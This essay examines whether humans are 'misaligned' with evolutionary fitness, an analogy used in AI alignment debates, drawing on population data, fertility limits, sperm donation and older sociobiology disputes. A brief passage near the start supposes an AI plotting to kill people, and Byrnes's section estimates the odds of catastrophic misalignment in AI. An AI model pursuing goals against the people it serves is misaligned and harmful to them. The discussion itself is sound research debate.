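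A commenter on Cannell's earlier essay made the same point with an example from AI. If you could look inside an AI system and saw that it was plotting to kill you, the commenter argued, you would surely count this as evidence even though you were still alive. Cannell agreed that mental states observed inside an AI would be legitimate evidence, but said that one's own predictions about the AI would not. The commenter replied that his evidence was also observable, since transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, say they would leave their biological bodies at the first opportunity.

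After that concession, the charge of circularity applies only to someone who treats a future extinction as if it had already happened. Reporting what people want now is not circular. It is less clear how much this tells us about the future, and Cannell's reply is stronger here. He doubts that opinions from 1900 would have helped much in predicting 2023. The people who discuss these questions online are also an unusual sample of humanity, as the commenter who cited their views as evidence admitted.

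Cannell wrote that people would hope for "some decoupling eventually" between human aims and biological evolution, since the alternative was to be fruitful and multiply forever. A commenter replied that this hope was misalignment. Cannell accepted that he is somewhat misaligned with fitness if it is defined by literal DNA molecules, though not completely, since he was about to have a child. He thought his own case hardly mattered because he is not a species.

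Another commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* reduced the disagreement to which of two possible worlds we live in. In World A, human drives are good proxies for fitness only while conditions resemble ancestral ones and people have limited power. In World B, the drives keep people aligned with fitness even when their conditions and power change greatly. The commenter thought we live in World A. Cannell answered that ancestral conditions ended about ten thousand years ago and the human population has grown enormously since. He added that even World A would be a partial success if a few million people remained, in bodies or detailed simulations.

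Population growth since the invention of farming counts in favour of World B, because conditions changed a great deal and the drives still produced children. But for most of that time people had little power to satisfy the drives without having children. The past is therefore much better evidence of how the drives work in new conditions than of how they work when people have more power.

### Soares's offer

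Soares had applied the question to individuals a year earlier in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), posted under the name So8res. He extends his point about food to scenery and art by imagining that someone offers to replace your enjoyment of them with a module that does the same useful work by calculation. If you worry that this will put off potential mates, the offer includes exactly enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares would refuse, and he invites readers to check whether their own objections have anything to do with how many descendants they would leave.

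His sharper version is an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to build whatever would best spread your particular genes. He expects most people to find this offer abhorrent, though it would be about the best imaginable for someone who wanted only inclusive fitness.

A sincere refusal shows that spreading one's genes is not a person's only or overriding aim, but the person may still give it some weight. A music lover would also refuse to die so that a machine could fill the world with music, and her refusal wouldn't show that she didn't care for music. Fear of death could also explain the refusal. Soares says he would eagerly accept the exchange if the replacement pursued everything he himself would want on reflection, which suggests that he objects to the replacement's purpose rather than to dying. But he also expects that such a replacement would soon bring him back to life, so the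 two offers differ in more than the replacement's purpose.

The experiment tells us nothing about results, either. Someone can refuse the offer and raise ten children.

One reader objected that agreeing to give up art, or to be killed for the sake of one's genes, would make a person look very odd to friends and possible partners. Even a creature bent on spreading its genes should therefore say no, and may do better if it sincerely believes its answer. If that is right, hypothetical questions can't settle what people are optimising for. But the more completely people hide the aim from themselves, the less sense it makes to say that they want fitness for its own sake. Real choices, in which people could easily have had more children without anyone knowing, are better evidence than answers to a hypothetical offer.

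*Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal to Soares's post, describes people the writer knew who made all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. It defines a maximiser as an agent making its best attempt, so someone using rough proxies could still be a mediocre one. The writer later marked the essay as deprecated, after other readers explained that Soares meant something stricter. Her acquaintances do show that people can organise their lives around fitness-like aims. To show that they want fitness itself, one would have to find out whether they would accept unhappier children in exchange for more grandchildren.

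### Byrnes's graded claims

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, tried to separate the claims people had been conflating. Each claim is about both a learning process that rewards X and the agent that process produces. For humans, X is inclusive fitness.

1. The agent will not necessarily desire X explicitly.
2. The agent cannot possibly desire X explicitly.
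3. Without special precautions, the agent will fail catastrophically to achieve X at all, with some probability that each disputant has to fill in.
4. If the agent ends up wanting Y, which differs from X but goes along with it, it will still bring about a lot of X.

Byrnes thinks humans confirm Claim 1. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and many who have don't donate eggs or sperm, even though they know it would increase theirs. He thinks humans also refute Claim 2, because in a world this large someone almost certainly understands inclusive fitness and wants to maximise their own.

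Cannell disputed Claim 1. He said that an ancient Sumerian who lived to secure the success of his children and kin did explicitly desire fitness, and that it would be ridiculous to require him to hold the modern biological concept. But Cannell also asked how the Sumerian could literally have been optimising for inclusive fitness when the term dates from 1964. This is why Claim 1 still holds. The Sumerian wanted something very close to fitness, which makes him an example of Y.

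On Claim 3, Byrnes agrees with Cannell that people today are far from catastrophic failure, but he does not extend this result to AI. He reads Soares as putting the probability of catastrophic failure in AI at perhaps 90% or more. His own guess is about 50% for the kind of AI learning algorithm he expects. He bases that guess on how the algorithm would work, and thinks evolution is too different to be useful evidence.

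Most of the disagreement about humans is over Claim 4. The Sumerian's love of his family is about as good a stand-in for fitness as selection could have produced in the circumstances, but Byrnes doubts that a good stand-in is always good enough. The more an agent can reshape itself and its surroundings, the more X and Y can diverge. If people abandoned DNA by uploading their minds to computers, he would count that as a case where Claim 4 fails.

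Soares similarly argues that two goals that lead to the same behavior in ordinary circumstances can lead to very different behavior in an agent powerful enough to push each to its limit. The commenter TurnTrout thought that this argument proves too much. If a copy of you differed only in valuing coffee at $40 a month, it would be odd to conclude that the two of you must become badly misaligned as soon as one of you gained great power. So whether a mismatch matters once an agent is powerful depends on whether that agent can get more of what it values by giving up what the other values, as people can when they use contraception to have sex or a career without having children.

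Byrnes and Cannell also compared humans with different alternatives. Cannell stressed that humans could have been much less aligned with inclusive genetic fitness, for example if nobody had cared about biological children or kin. Byrnes agreed, but stressed that they could also have been far more aligned, with men paying their life savings to donate sperm.

### The earlier dispute over counting offspring

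Evolutionary researchers had argued about much of this in the 1980s. Daniel Vining had called the relation between social and reproductive success the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. The anthropologist Donald Symons was among those who responded, in *Reproductive success and adaptation* (1987). Behavioural ecologists and anthropologists such as Laura Betzig and Paul Turke formed one side of the debate, and studied how behaviour affects reproduction in the conditions people live in. According to Cronk (2001), early questions included whether people generally favour relatives and whether parents invest in their children in ways that leave the parents with more descendants.

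Much of this work rested on a prediction, stated by Crook and Crook, that people try, consciously or not, to optimise their reproductive success. They studied Tibetan marriages in which one woman has several husbands, and concluded from counts of offspring that the custom increases fitness in some circumstances.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, replied that such counts do not test claims about how the mind evolved. An adaptation is a feature that past selection shaped for some function, so its present effect on reproduction can hide a real adaptation or suggest one that does not exist. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, people with the highest fevers may have fewer children than people with none, because those without fever were never ill. A trait can also go with large families only because something else causes both.

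Symons objected partly because no result would have counted against the hypotheses. Napoleon Chagnon had found that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children than other men of the same age. Turke took this as support for the idea that striving for a fierce reputation is an adaptation that men use where it is advantageous. But many motives could produce the same correlation, and Symons thought that if it had been absent, Chagnon would not have rejected the idea that men strive for what their culture admires. He made the same objection to the Tibetan study. Landlords, taxes and monasteries have not existed for long enough to shape a mental mechanism, and Crook and Crook had not proposed a particular mechanism to test with their figures.

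Symons preferred to look at plainly harmful behaviour. Among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. A smoker might walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day, for a supply that lasted 12 hours. Smokers were poorer, and poorer men were less likely to marry. Symons saw no reason to look for a hidden genetic benefit. The habit shows how a new substance acts on old brain mechanisms, and it reveals more about those mechanisms than the smoker's number of children does.

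*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) describes a case whose mechanism is better understood. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. Apparently, a mechanism treats closeness in early childhood as a sign of kinship, which was reliable when the children who grew up together were mostly siblings. A researcher committed to finding present benefits could invent some, for instance that strangers are easier to deceive than people who have known one from infancy. Tooby and Cosmides think the avoidance's current effect on fitness is irrelevant to explaining it.

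Tooby and Cosmides also argue that selection could not have produced a creature that chooses actions by their fitness, because nobody can observe fitness at the moment of acting. Whether a six-month-old's body devotes 12% or 14% of its energy to the immune system may affect reproduction at the age of 42, but the infant cannot find out. The fitness of an option also depends on how all the alternatives would have turned out. Organisms therefore have to rely on proxies. Tooby and Cosmides write that if people maximise anything, they are "ancestral-environment fitness-cue maximizers".

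This argument rules out a brain that tracks fitness directly and bases every decision on it, but a person could still learn some biology and consciously aim to spread their genes. They would have to rely on guesswork, as people do when they pursue other distant goals whose results they will never see.

On the other side, Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, thought it very weak to explain present behaviour by past advantages, and Turke complained that nobody can observe the past directly. Turke also proposed that consciousness evolved to cope with new social conditions by imagining what might happen, which would explain how behaviour could remain adaptive in a changed world. Symons agreed that people imagine scenarios but found the hypothesis too vague to test, because surprisingly adaptive behaviour must have some cause in the brain and nearly any mechanism would fit. Tooby and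 Cosmides allowed that behaviour too beneficial to be a coincidence is a clue to some underlying adaptation. By the late 1990s, Daly and Wilson's *Human evolutionary psychology and animal behaviour* was grouping the rival schools together because all of them wanted to understand how people process information and make decisions.

Symons's most useful point for the debate about alignment is that humans have no fitness-maximising track to leave. He was answering Turke, who had described harmful behaviour in new environments as possibly "off track". A hand with six fingers departs from a design that specifies five, but nothing in the human design specifies maximal fitness, and there was no designer who wanted it. A brain with only the rule "have as many surviving offspring as possible" would be like a chess program with only the rule "win". Symons thus rejected the idea that humans are failed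 fitness-maximisers, without supposing that they are successful ones, more than thirty years before TekhneMakre gave up the word "misaligned".

Symons's argument limits what either side can infer from a birth rate. Parents may have a large family without wanting fitness, and people whose evolved drives work as they always did may still have a small one. Family size is evidence about motives only when combined with evidence about what people knew and could have done. Symons himself draws on such evidence when he writes that most people in industrial societies consciously choose to have far fewer children than they could, and that they know they could have more because they know couples of ordinary means who do. That choice is hard to reconcile with a dominant wish to spread one's genes.

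Tooby and Cosmides thought it mattered little whether modern behaviour as a whole is adaptive, since the evolved design would be the same in foragers and in astronauts orbiting Pluto. But Tooby also remarked to Symons, anticipating Cannell, that people can't have been behaving too maladaptively since the invention of farming, because there are so many more of them than there were before.

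## Does human population growth show that evolved drives still serve fitness?

Tooby's remark and Cannell's score both rest on the size of the human population, which is the most obvious evidence if we judge alignment by how well genes have spread. About 4 million people were alive 11,000 years ago, around the start of farming, according to *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis. *Livestock–wildlife interactions* gives about 600 million for 1700 and over 6 billion for 2003. The United Nations (2024) gives 8.2 billion for 2024.

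### Humans beside other mammals

Ecologists often compare species by biomass, the combined weight of all their members, because counting individuals favours small animals. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates human biomass at 398 million tonnes by multiplying 7.95 billion people by an average weight of 50 kilograms, children included. Humans make up 36% of all mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59%, and wild mammals 5%.

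At the same average weight, 4 million people would have weighed 0.2 million tonnes, or about 0.2% of the 90 million tonnes that Our World in Data gives for land mammals 10,000 years ago. That total is uncertain. *Circling the drain* gives 300 million tons for all vertebrates at about that time, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticizes journalists and campaigners for largely ignoring how uncertain such estimates are. Still, no plausible correction to the total would hide a change this large.

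Cannell says humans outnumber the other great apes by more than 10,000 to one, but he gives no ape numbers. CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2023), a report for the treaty on trade in endangered species, projects around 300,000 western lowland gorillas by 2020 and estimates 6,800 Grauer's gorillas, an eastern subspecies. *Mapping suitable great ape habitat in and around the Lobéké National Park* gives figures for the four chimpanzee subspecies that add up to between 380,000 and 458,000, while *Human-Borne Pathogens* gives a chimpanzee total of 172,000 to 300,000. All these numbers are rough because, as the *Abundance Annex* to a series of reports on apes explains, surveyors usually count nests rather than apes.

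| Ape population | Number | People alive today per ape |
|---|---|---|
| Grauer's gorillas | 6,800 | 1.2 million |
| Chimpanzees, lowest estimate | 172,000 | 48,000 |
| Western lowland gorillas | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Chimpanzees, highest estimate | 458,000 | 18,000 |
| Chimpanzees around 1900 | 1 million | 8,200 |

Cannell's comparison is right for apes today but would be slightly wrong for the chimpanzees of 1900. Ape numbers have fallen since then, largely because people hunt apes, clear their forests and infect them with diseases, so part of the human lead comes from this decline.

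I think the comparison before farming is more informative. There were then about four million humans, only about four times the number of chimpanzees in 1900, and they already had human brains and much the same drives as people have now. The human population has since multiplied about 2,000 times, and most of that growth did not come from a difference between human and ape drives.

### How the population grew

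Take 5 million people 12,000 years ago as a round starting figure. The population has since multiplied by 8.2 billion / 5 million = 1,640. At 28 years a generation, 12,000 years is about 429 generations, so the average growth factor per generation is

1,640^(1/429) ≈ 1.017

That is a gain of about 1.7%. If two surviving children per couple keep a population stable, the average couple left about 2.03 children who survived to reproduce. If couples had left three, the same growth would have taken 18 generations, or about 500 years. Over most of the period, early deaths must have offset nearly all births beyond two per couple.

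The average also combines two very different growth rates. The population grew by about 1.2% per generation until 1700 and has grown by about 25% per generation since. Evolved drives can hardly have changed enough in a dozen generations to explain the faster growth.

Children became much more likely to survive to adulthood. In most societies before modern medicine, roughly half died before then. If women have four children each and two die young, the population stays level. If clean water, vaccines and a reliable food supply save nearly all of them, the population almost doubles every generation, even though women are having no more children than before. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. Typically death rates fell first and birth rates followed decades later, and the population grew rapidly in between.

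Births per woman rose for a time in some places, such as 18th-century England, where people began to marry earlier. But women worldwide now have far fewer children than women did in 1700, so the overall change in births per woman since then has reduced population growth. Falling mortality therefore accounts for all of the net growth. Some of the increase comes from longer lives rather than reproduction, because more generations are alive at once when people live longer. Global life expectancy reached 73.3 years in 2024, according to Dawn's *World population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s, United Nations says* (2024).

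In its 2024 projection, which is still its flagship, the UN Population Division expects the world population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, 700 million fewer than it projected a decade earlier. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author forecast an earlier and lower peak of 9 billion in 2056, in a paper covered by the Chinese news outlet 红星新闻 in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026). In both forecasts, growth ends because people have fewer children rather than because food runs out.

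### Genes A and B

Population growth is different from the spread of a gene. TekhneMakre illustrates this with two genes in the discussion of *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. Gene A, the allele described earlier, slightly helps its carriers but lowers everyone's reproduction. Gene B slightly harms its carriers but helps everyone.

Suppose, for example, that individuals without A leave an average of 1.04 offspring when A is absent from the population, and that this average falls steadily to 0.94 as A spreads to everyone. Suppose also that carriers always leave an average of 0.02 more offspring than non-carriers.

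| Share carrying A | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Half | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Almost all | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Carriers of A do better in every row, so A keeps spreading, and a population that was growing by 4% a generation ends up shrinking by 4%. The same table also covers gene B if we treat those without A as B's carriers. They do worse in every row, so B disappears, even though a population consisting only of them would grow.

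The population is largest when half its members carry A. Anyone judging by size at that point would conclude that the population was doing better than ever, even though the gene is spreading and will later shrink it.

One reader objected that relative frequency is a poor measure of success. Gene drives, stretches of DNA that get into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm and so spread even when they harm the animal, would score very well on it. So would a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100%. The reader also asked how the measure would apply if the species went extinct. TekhneMakre asked by what standard such outcomes count as failures. Another commenter agreed that gene drives have high fitness at the level of the gene, and added that selection does not act to prevent extinction.

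The disagreement is partly about what a measure of fitness is for. The reader and Cannell want one that distinguishes a flourishing species from a ruined one, which relative frequency cannot do, while TekhneMakre wants one that predicts which genes will spread. The commenter who had defended TekhneMakre proposed a fair test by asking the reader to show, by simulation or argument, that gene B would become common. The reader did not do this and deferred to the longer exchange between TekhneMakre and Cannell.

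TekhneMakre acknowledged that selection comes closer to favouring sheer numbers while a species has room to expand. Farming and industry gave humans a great deal of room, so the two measures may have conflicted less for much of the last 12,000 years than they do in the table. Even then, we cannot tell from total growth whether the people who could have had more children did so.

### Growth as a by-product

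The history of biomass gives some support to TekhneMakre's suspicion that human numbers reflect power more than shared aims. The total weight of the world's mammals is about four times what it was in 1850. Our World in Data attributes this increase to energy that wild animals never had access to, through fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser, more productive crops and land cleared for livestock. People developed these for profit, comfort and security, and few were thinking about their descendants' share of the gene pool.

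Cattle show why a species' numbers are weak evidence that its drives serve fitness. A commenter who defended Cannell's view suggested total body mass as a good approximation of evolutionary success, and noted that only cattle beat humans, because people breed them for food. Cattle make up 38% of mammal biomass and humans 36%. Since the cattle share depends on human demand for beef and milk, it doesn't suggest that cattle have drives unusually well suited to spreading their genes.

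Humans differ from cattle in that they built the farms themselves, partly to satisfy drives that selection had favoured, such as hunger and the desire to keep their children alive. Where parents had their children vaccinated out of love, that love, a proxy for fitness, raised the number of surviving offspring in conditions quite unlike the ancestral ones. I think this is the best evidence for Cannell's side in population growth. It shows that the drive to keep one's children alive still serves fitness when people gain more power. But we can learn little from it about whether the drives that lead people to have children still serve fitness, because the growth came from falling mortality.

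### How many people would be enough?

In an earlier online exchange, one participant said that Darwin would be "vaguely satisfied" with 7 billion humans instead of a million. His critic asked why natural selection should be satisfied with 7 billion but not with a million, since a million is also more than a thousand. The critic could make sense of treating fitness as a pretend goal of selection, but not of adding a point at which selection would be satisfied. The first participant agreed that the metaphor was strained and made a weaker claim instead, that human goals are not anathema to natural selection.

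Cannell offers two thresholds, and neither helps much. The first compares humans with a typical ape, so the result depends on which ape he picks and the date of the comparison. The second, extinction, is less arbitrary, but every living species passes it, including Grauer's gorillas, which number 6,800.

Cannell would answer that extinction is the right threshold because he is asking a narrower question, whether becoming intelligent destroys a species. But he concedes that nobody would be here to discuss the matter if human ancestors had become too clever to reproduce. People were bound to find that their own species had survived, however dangerous intelligence is, so we cannot judge the danger from human survival alone.

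To get round this he looks for other species. If intelligence often led to extinction, he argues, archaeologists should find the remains of clever dinosaurs, elephant-like animals that built cities, or a whale Atlantis. They have found none. But suppose that n other species on Earth became as intelligent as humans, and that each had a chance f of dying out as a result. The probability of finding no such failures, assuming that every failure left traces, is

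(1 − f)ⁿ

If n is 0, this equals 1 whatever f is, and the empty record is no evidence about the danger. One commenter made this point by listing three explanations for the missing ruins: failure is rare, intelligence is rare, or intelligent species soon leave biology behind, so that only one such transition ever happens on a planet. He favoured a mixture of the last two. There is also no sign of another species that succeeded. A second species with cities and 8 billion members would be hard to overlook, so n is very probably 0.

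Survivorship does not explain why the human population is so large, since a population of 10 million could also have included people who wondered whether evolved drives still serve fitness. Technology and falling mortality explain most of the population's size.

### Selection between groups

Cannell also disputed the claim that selection acts only on a gene's share within its species. If gene A is too successful, he said, the species carrying it may die out and be replaced by others, which favours species with protection against such genes. He pointed to the defences that organisms have evolved against retroviruses and other DNA that harms the body by copying itself. A species also consists of many local groups with limited gene flow between them, and groups ruined by a selfish gene may lose out to their neighbours.

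With the invented numbers, this can matter. If two isolated groups start at equal size, and everyone in the first carries A while nobody in the second does, the second is about 3,000 times as large as the first after 100 generations. But this depends on the groups staying isolated. A single migrant carrying A has an advantage in the second group, and if the gene is not lost by chance early on, it will take over there too. TekhneMakre granted that selection between groups and species exists but thought that the vast majority of selection happens within a gene pool. He added that misalignment becomes impossible by definition if you pick out an extreme result of a search and declare that the search was for that result all along.

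A reader who sided with Cannell described selection between species as some species leaving more descendant species than others, as the ancestor of all mammals did. Selection of this kind would not favor a species for having a large population, and *Homo sapiens* has so far left no descendant species.

A bolder argument for human alignment is that weaker reproductive drives made the population boom possible. On this view, people who were less obsessed with babies had more time to maintain their communities and think about their surroundings, which eventually led to industry. If the human sex drive had been stronger in the distant past, fewer people might be alive in 2026. A sceptic replied that nobody could define or measure such an effect, whereas the number of babies people have is easy to measure and is well below the number they could have.

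Even if the defence is right about the history, that would not show that selection favoured weaker drives for this reason. Selection in the Stone Age could not favour a trait because the trait would help bring about factories thousands of years later. The trait had to help its carriers or their relatives reproduce at the time. A drive that left its carriers with fewer children while their inventions fed everyone equally would be a case of gene B, and would have died out long before anyone built a factory.

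## How far do people fall short of the children they could have?

A population can grow while its members pass up most of their chances to have children. To tell whether they do, we must compare the number of children people have with the number they could have had. The first number is easy to find, but the second depends on whom we compare people with, so the estimated shortfall for a parent of two can range from zero to more than 99%.

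### Current birth rates

Demographers usually report the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at the current rate for each age. The calculation also assumes that she survives to the end of her childbearing years (Our World in Data, *Fertility rate, total*, 2026).

| Place | Births per woman | Period |
|---|---|---|
| World | 2.25 | 2024 |
| Chad | about 6.1 | 2023 |
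| United States | 1.57 | 2025 |
| Italy | 1.14 | 2025 |
| South Korea | 0.9 | July to September 2026 |

The world figure comes from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which gives 3.31 for 1990. The American figure is a Wall Street Journal calculation from provisional federal data, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. Italy's rate comes from Istat's *Indicatori demografici* (2026). Avvenire's *Nascite in caduta libera, l’Italia non inverte la rotta* (2026) reports that it is the country's lowest on record.

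South Korea's rate is low but rising. Births in the first nine months of 2026 were 14.3% higher than a year earlier, the fastest growth since records began in 1981, according to The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026). The statistics ministry attributes the rise to more marriages, more people in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. But Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports that 11.7% fewer couples married that September than a year earlier.

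Replacement level is the rate at which each generation of women has just enough daughters to replace itself. Women bear about 105 boys for every 100 girls, so they need about 2.05 births to have one daughter. If a share s of girls survives to have children, then

replacement level ≈ 2.05 / s

In a rich country s is about 0.98, which gives a replacement level of 2.1. If s is 0.93, replacement level is 2.20, about the figure that Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick use for the whole world, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), concludes that humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, for the first time. The UN's central projection puts this two decades away. About 110 countries are already below 2.1, according to Chamie's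 *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (2026). The main exceptions are in Africa and Central Asia, according to IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026).

The total fertility rate also falls when women merely postpone births. Suppose every woman has exactly two children, but the average age at birth rises by a tenth of a year every year. About a tenth of each year's births then move to later years, and the rate drops to 1.8 although nobody has a smaller family. Some of this is happening in the United States, where birth rates are falling among women in their twenties and rising among those aged 30 to 45, according to NPR's *U.S. birth rate drops to record low* (2026). But postponement can't explain the whole decline. Istat's *I percorsi di vita delle generazioni* (2026) counts the children Italian women had by the end of their reproductive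 lives, and finds a continuous fall from the women born in 1934 to those born in 1974.

Averages also don't show how many people have no children. About 15% of American women reach their late forties without any, as do more than a quarter of Japanese women born in the mid-1970s. Zazoom's *Istat* (2026), a news digest, reports that one in four Italian women is childless but gives no age group, so some of them may still become mothers. Childlessness is more common among men. In Norway, which has unusually good records of fathers, about a quarter of men are childless at 45.

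Cannell estimates that perhaps under half of men reproduce, but about three quarters of Norwegian men do. His estimate is plausible only if it includes boys who died in childhood, who made up a large share of all males for most of history.

### How many children are possible?

Demographers say a population has natural fertility if couples do nothing to stop having children after a certain number. Such populations average about six births per woman, with wide variation. The !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari, averaged fewer than five. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, some women marry late or lose their husbands, and disease leaves others infertile.

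The usual benchmark for high fertility is the Hutterites, a religious community of farmers on the North American plains. *The Social Biology of Very High Fertility Among the Hutterites* (Eaton and Mayer, 1953) found that married women who had finished having children by 1950 typically had more than ten. Hutterites rejected contraception but accepted modern medicine. They also owned their property in common, so an extra child cost its parents little.

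Even ten is below the biological limit. *A Framework for Analyzing the Proximate Determinants of Fertility* (Bongaarts, 1978) estimated that a woman would have about 15 children if she lived with a partner throughout her fertile years and neither breastfed nor used birth control. Guinness World Records credits the wife of Feodor Vassilyev, an 18th-century Russian peasant, with 69 children: 16 pairs of twins, seven sets of triplets and four sets of quadruplets. This is hard to believe, because all 27 pregnancies would have had to be multiple births.

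The number of children a man can have depends mainly on how many women bear them. The most famous case is Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727 and supposedly had 888 children. The psychologist Dorothy Einon argued in 1998 that this number was implausible, since a man cannot tell when a woman is fertile and most sex does not lead to pregnancy.

Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, used a computer simulation to test whether the emperor could have fathered as many children as reported. A 1704 report gave him 600 sons after 32 years of rule, which implies about 1,171 children, or one every ten days. The simulated emperor had sex either with random women from a large population or with members of a fixed harem. The chance of conception on each day of a woman's cycle followed one of three published models. He reached the target by having sex an average of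 0.83 to 1.43 times a day, and a harem of 65 to 110 women was enough.

The simulation shows only that the reported number was possible. Only a despot had the opportunity to father so many children, since he controlled the women and could feed the children from a state treasury.

Sperm donation removes both requirements. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch donor, fathered at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements before a court in The Hague ordered him to stop donating in 2023. Donald Cline, an Indiana fertility doctor, secretly used his own sperm to father more than 90 children. Cline is one of the exceptions that TekhneMakre allows in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*.

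### What a sperm donor could gain

Very few men become sperm donors. The British fertility regulator registers several hundred new donors a year, many of them living abroad. Even if they all lived in Britain, they would be fewer than one in 10,000 of the country's men of eligible age.

Part of the explanation is that becoming a sperm donor is difficult. Clinics test semen quality, check for infections and inherited disease, and require repeated visits over several months. Allan Pacey and colleagues (2023) followed more than 11,000 men who applied to Cryos, a large sperm bank, in Denmark and the United States. Fewer than 4% became approved donors, and about 55% dropped out.

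The law also limits the reward. In Britain, clinics may use one man's sperm to create children in at most ten families, and the children can learn his identity at 18. The Dutch and Danish limits are 12 families. Some banks export sperm and allow many more families worldwide, but take the British limit and two children per family, which makes 20 children. If 4 of every 100 applicants succeed and 55 drop out, a man who is determined not to drop out has roughly a 4 / 45 chance of approval, or 9%. His expected gain is

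0.09 × 20 = 1.8 children

That figure is optimistic, because many donors never reach the limit. But a man who wanted above all to spread his genes would still find donating worthwhile. A few months of inconvenience would give him twice the fitness of an ordinary father, with no children to raise. The regulations therefore explain why few applicants become prolific donors, but they don't explain why so few men apply.

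Donating sperm can give a man many extra children for little effort only because few other men do it. Donated sperm, eggs and embryos together accounted for about one in 170 British births in 2019. If every man volunteered, about the same number of women would want donor sperm, so the average man would gain almost no extra children.

### The shortfall of a parent of two

We can measure the shortfall in children:

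shortfall = 1 − (actual children / possible children)

| Comparison | Possible children | Shortfall of a parent of two |
|---|---|---|
| Average American woman, 2025 | 1.57 | None (27% above) |
| Average woman in Chad | 6.1 | 67% |
| Hutterite wife | 10 | 80% |
| Father who also reaches the British donor limit | 22 | 91% |
| Vassilyev's wife, if the record is true | 69 | 97% |
| Meijer | 550 | 99.6% |
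| Moulay Ismail in the simulation | 1,171 | 99.8% |

Someone who says that people waste over 99% of their reproductive potential is comparing them with a handful of men. For a woman, the highest realistic figure is about 87%, based on Bongaarts's 15 births. Egg donation slightly raises the number of children she could have, but each round requires hormone injections and minor surgery and yields a limited number of eggs.

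The shortfall relative to past generations is much smaller if we count surviving children instead of births. A woman 500 years ago might have had six children and lost three. A modern parent whose two children both live falls short of her by 1 − 2/3, or 33%, rather than the 67% we get from counting births. In Chad today, about one child in ten dies before the age of five, so six births there leave more survivors than they would have in medieval Europe.

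The number of children a person could have also depends on age and money. Suppose a woman can have a child every two years and becomes infertile at 41. Starting at 20, she has time for about ten, but starting at 35, she has time for only three. If she has two, her shortfall is 80% counting from age 20 and 33% counting from 35. The higher figure is fairer if she chose to wait, and the lower one if she met a suitable partner only at 35. Similarly, a couple who can afford to feed and house only three children have not passed up the chance to raise ten.

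Birth timing has another, subtler effect. In a growing population, a child born sooner contributes more to the future gene pool, because its own descendants start multiplying sooner. Biologists weight a birth at the mother's age x by

e^(−rx)

where r is the population's yearly growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, a child born when the mother is 20 counts for e^0.15, or 1.16 times as much as one born when she is 35. In a population that shrinks by 1% a year the earlier child counts for only 0.86 times as much, so postponing births slightly helps a parent's genes, provided she still has the same number of children.

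### Why everyone cannot beat the average

The average relative fitness of a population is always 1:

average of (wᵢ / w̄) = w̄ / w̄ = 1

If every couple had ten children instead of two, the population would grow rapidly, but nobody's share of the gene pool would increase. A couple that had ten while everyone else had two would have five times the average. Any one person could therefore do much better, but not everyone could do so at once.

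The same number of children can also mean high relative fitness in one country and low relative fitness in another. If we take current birth rates as a rough average, a mother of two has a relative fitness of 2 / 0.9 = 2.2 in South Korea and 2 / 6.1 = 0.33 in Chad. Yet the mother in Chad may have had about as many children as she could, while the mother in South Korea may have been able to have many more.

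Men face a further limit because each child has one father and one mother. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, both sexes must therefore have the same average number of children. If one man monopolises 110 women, 109 other men have no partner. Moulay Ismail's total is possible for one man but could never be typical of men in general.

### Do other animals stop below the maximum?

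A human shortfall may not be unusual if other animals, which don't use contraception, also produce fewer young than they could. The ornithologist David Lack gave the classic explanation for why birds lay fewer eggs than they could in *The Significance of Clutch-size* (1947). Parents can bring only so much food to the nest, so each additional chick lowers the others' chances of survival. Lack argued that selection favours the clutch that produces the most surviving young, which may be much smaller than the largest clutch a female can lay.

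Biologists can test this by moving chicks between nests. Birds often raise more surviving young when they receive extra chicks, so they had laid fewer eggs than even Lack's principle predicts. *Lack's Clutch Size Hypothesis* (VanderWerf 1992) pooled many such experiments and found this pattern. The best-known example is the great tit, a small songbird that researchers have followed for decades in Wytham Woods near Oxford. *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment* (Boyce and Perrins 1987) reported an average clutch of about 8.5 eggs there, although clutches of around 12 would have been the most productive.

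One reason is that a larger clutch makes the mother less likely to survive. In an invented example, each egg in a clutch of n has a chance of 0.20 − 0.01n of becoming a breeding adult, and the mother has a chance of 0.60 − 0.04n of surviving to breed again, which would add one more breeding offspring.

| Eggs | Breeding offspring this year | Expected later offspring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
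| 8 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
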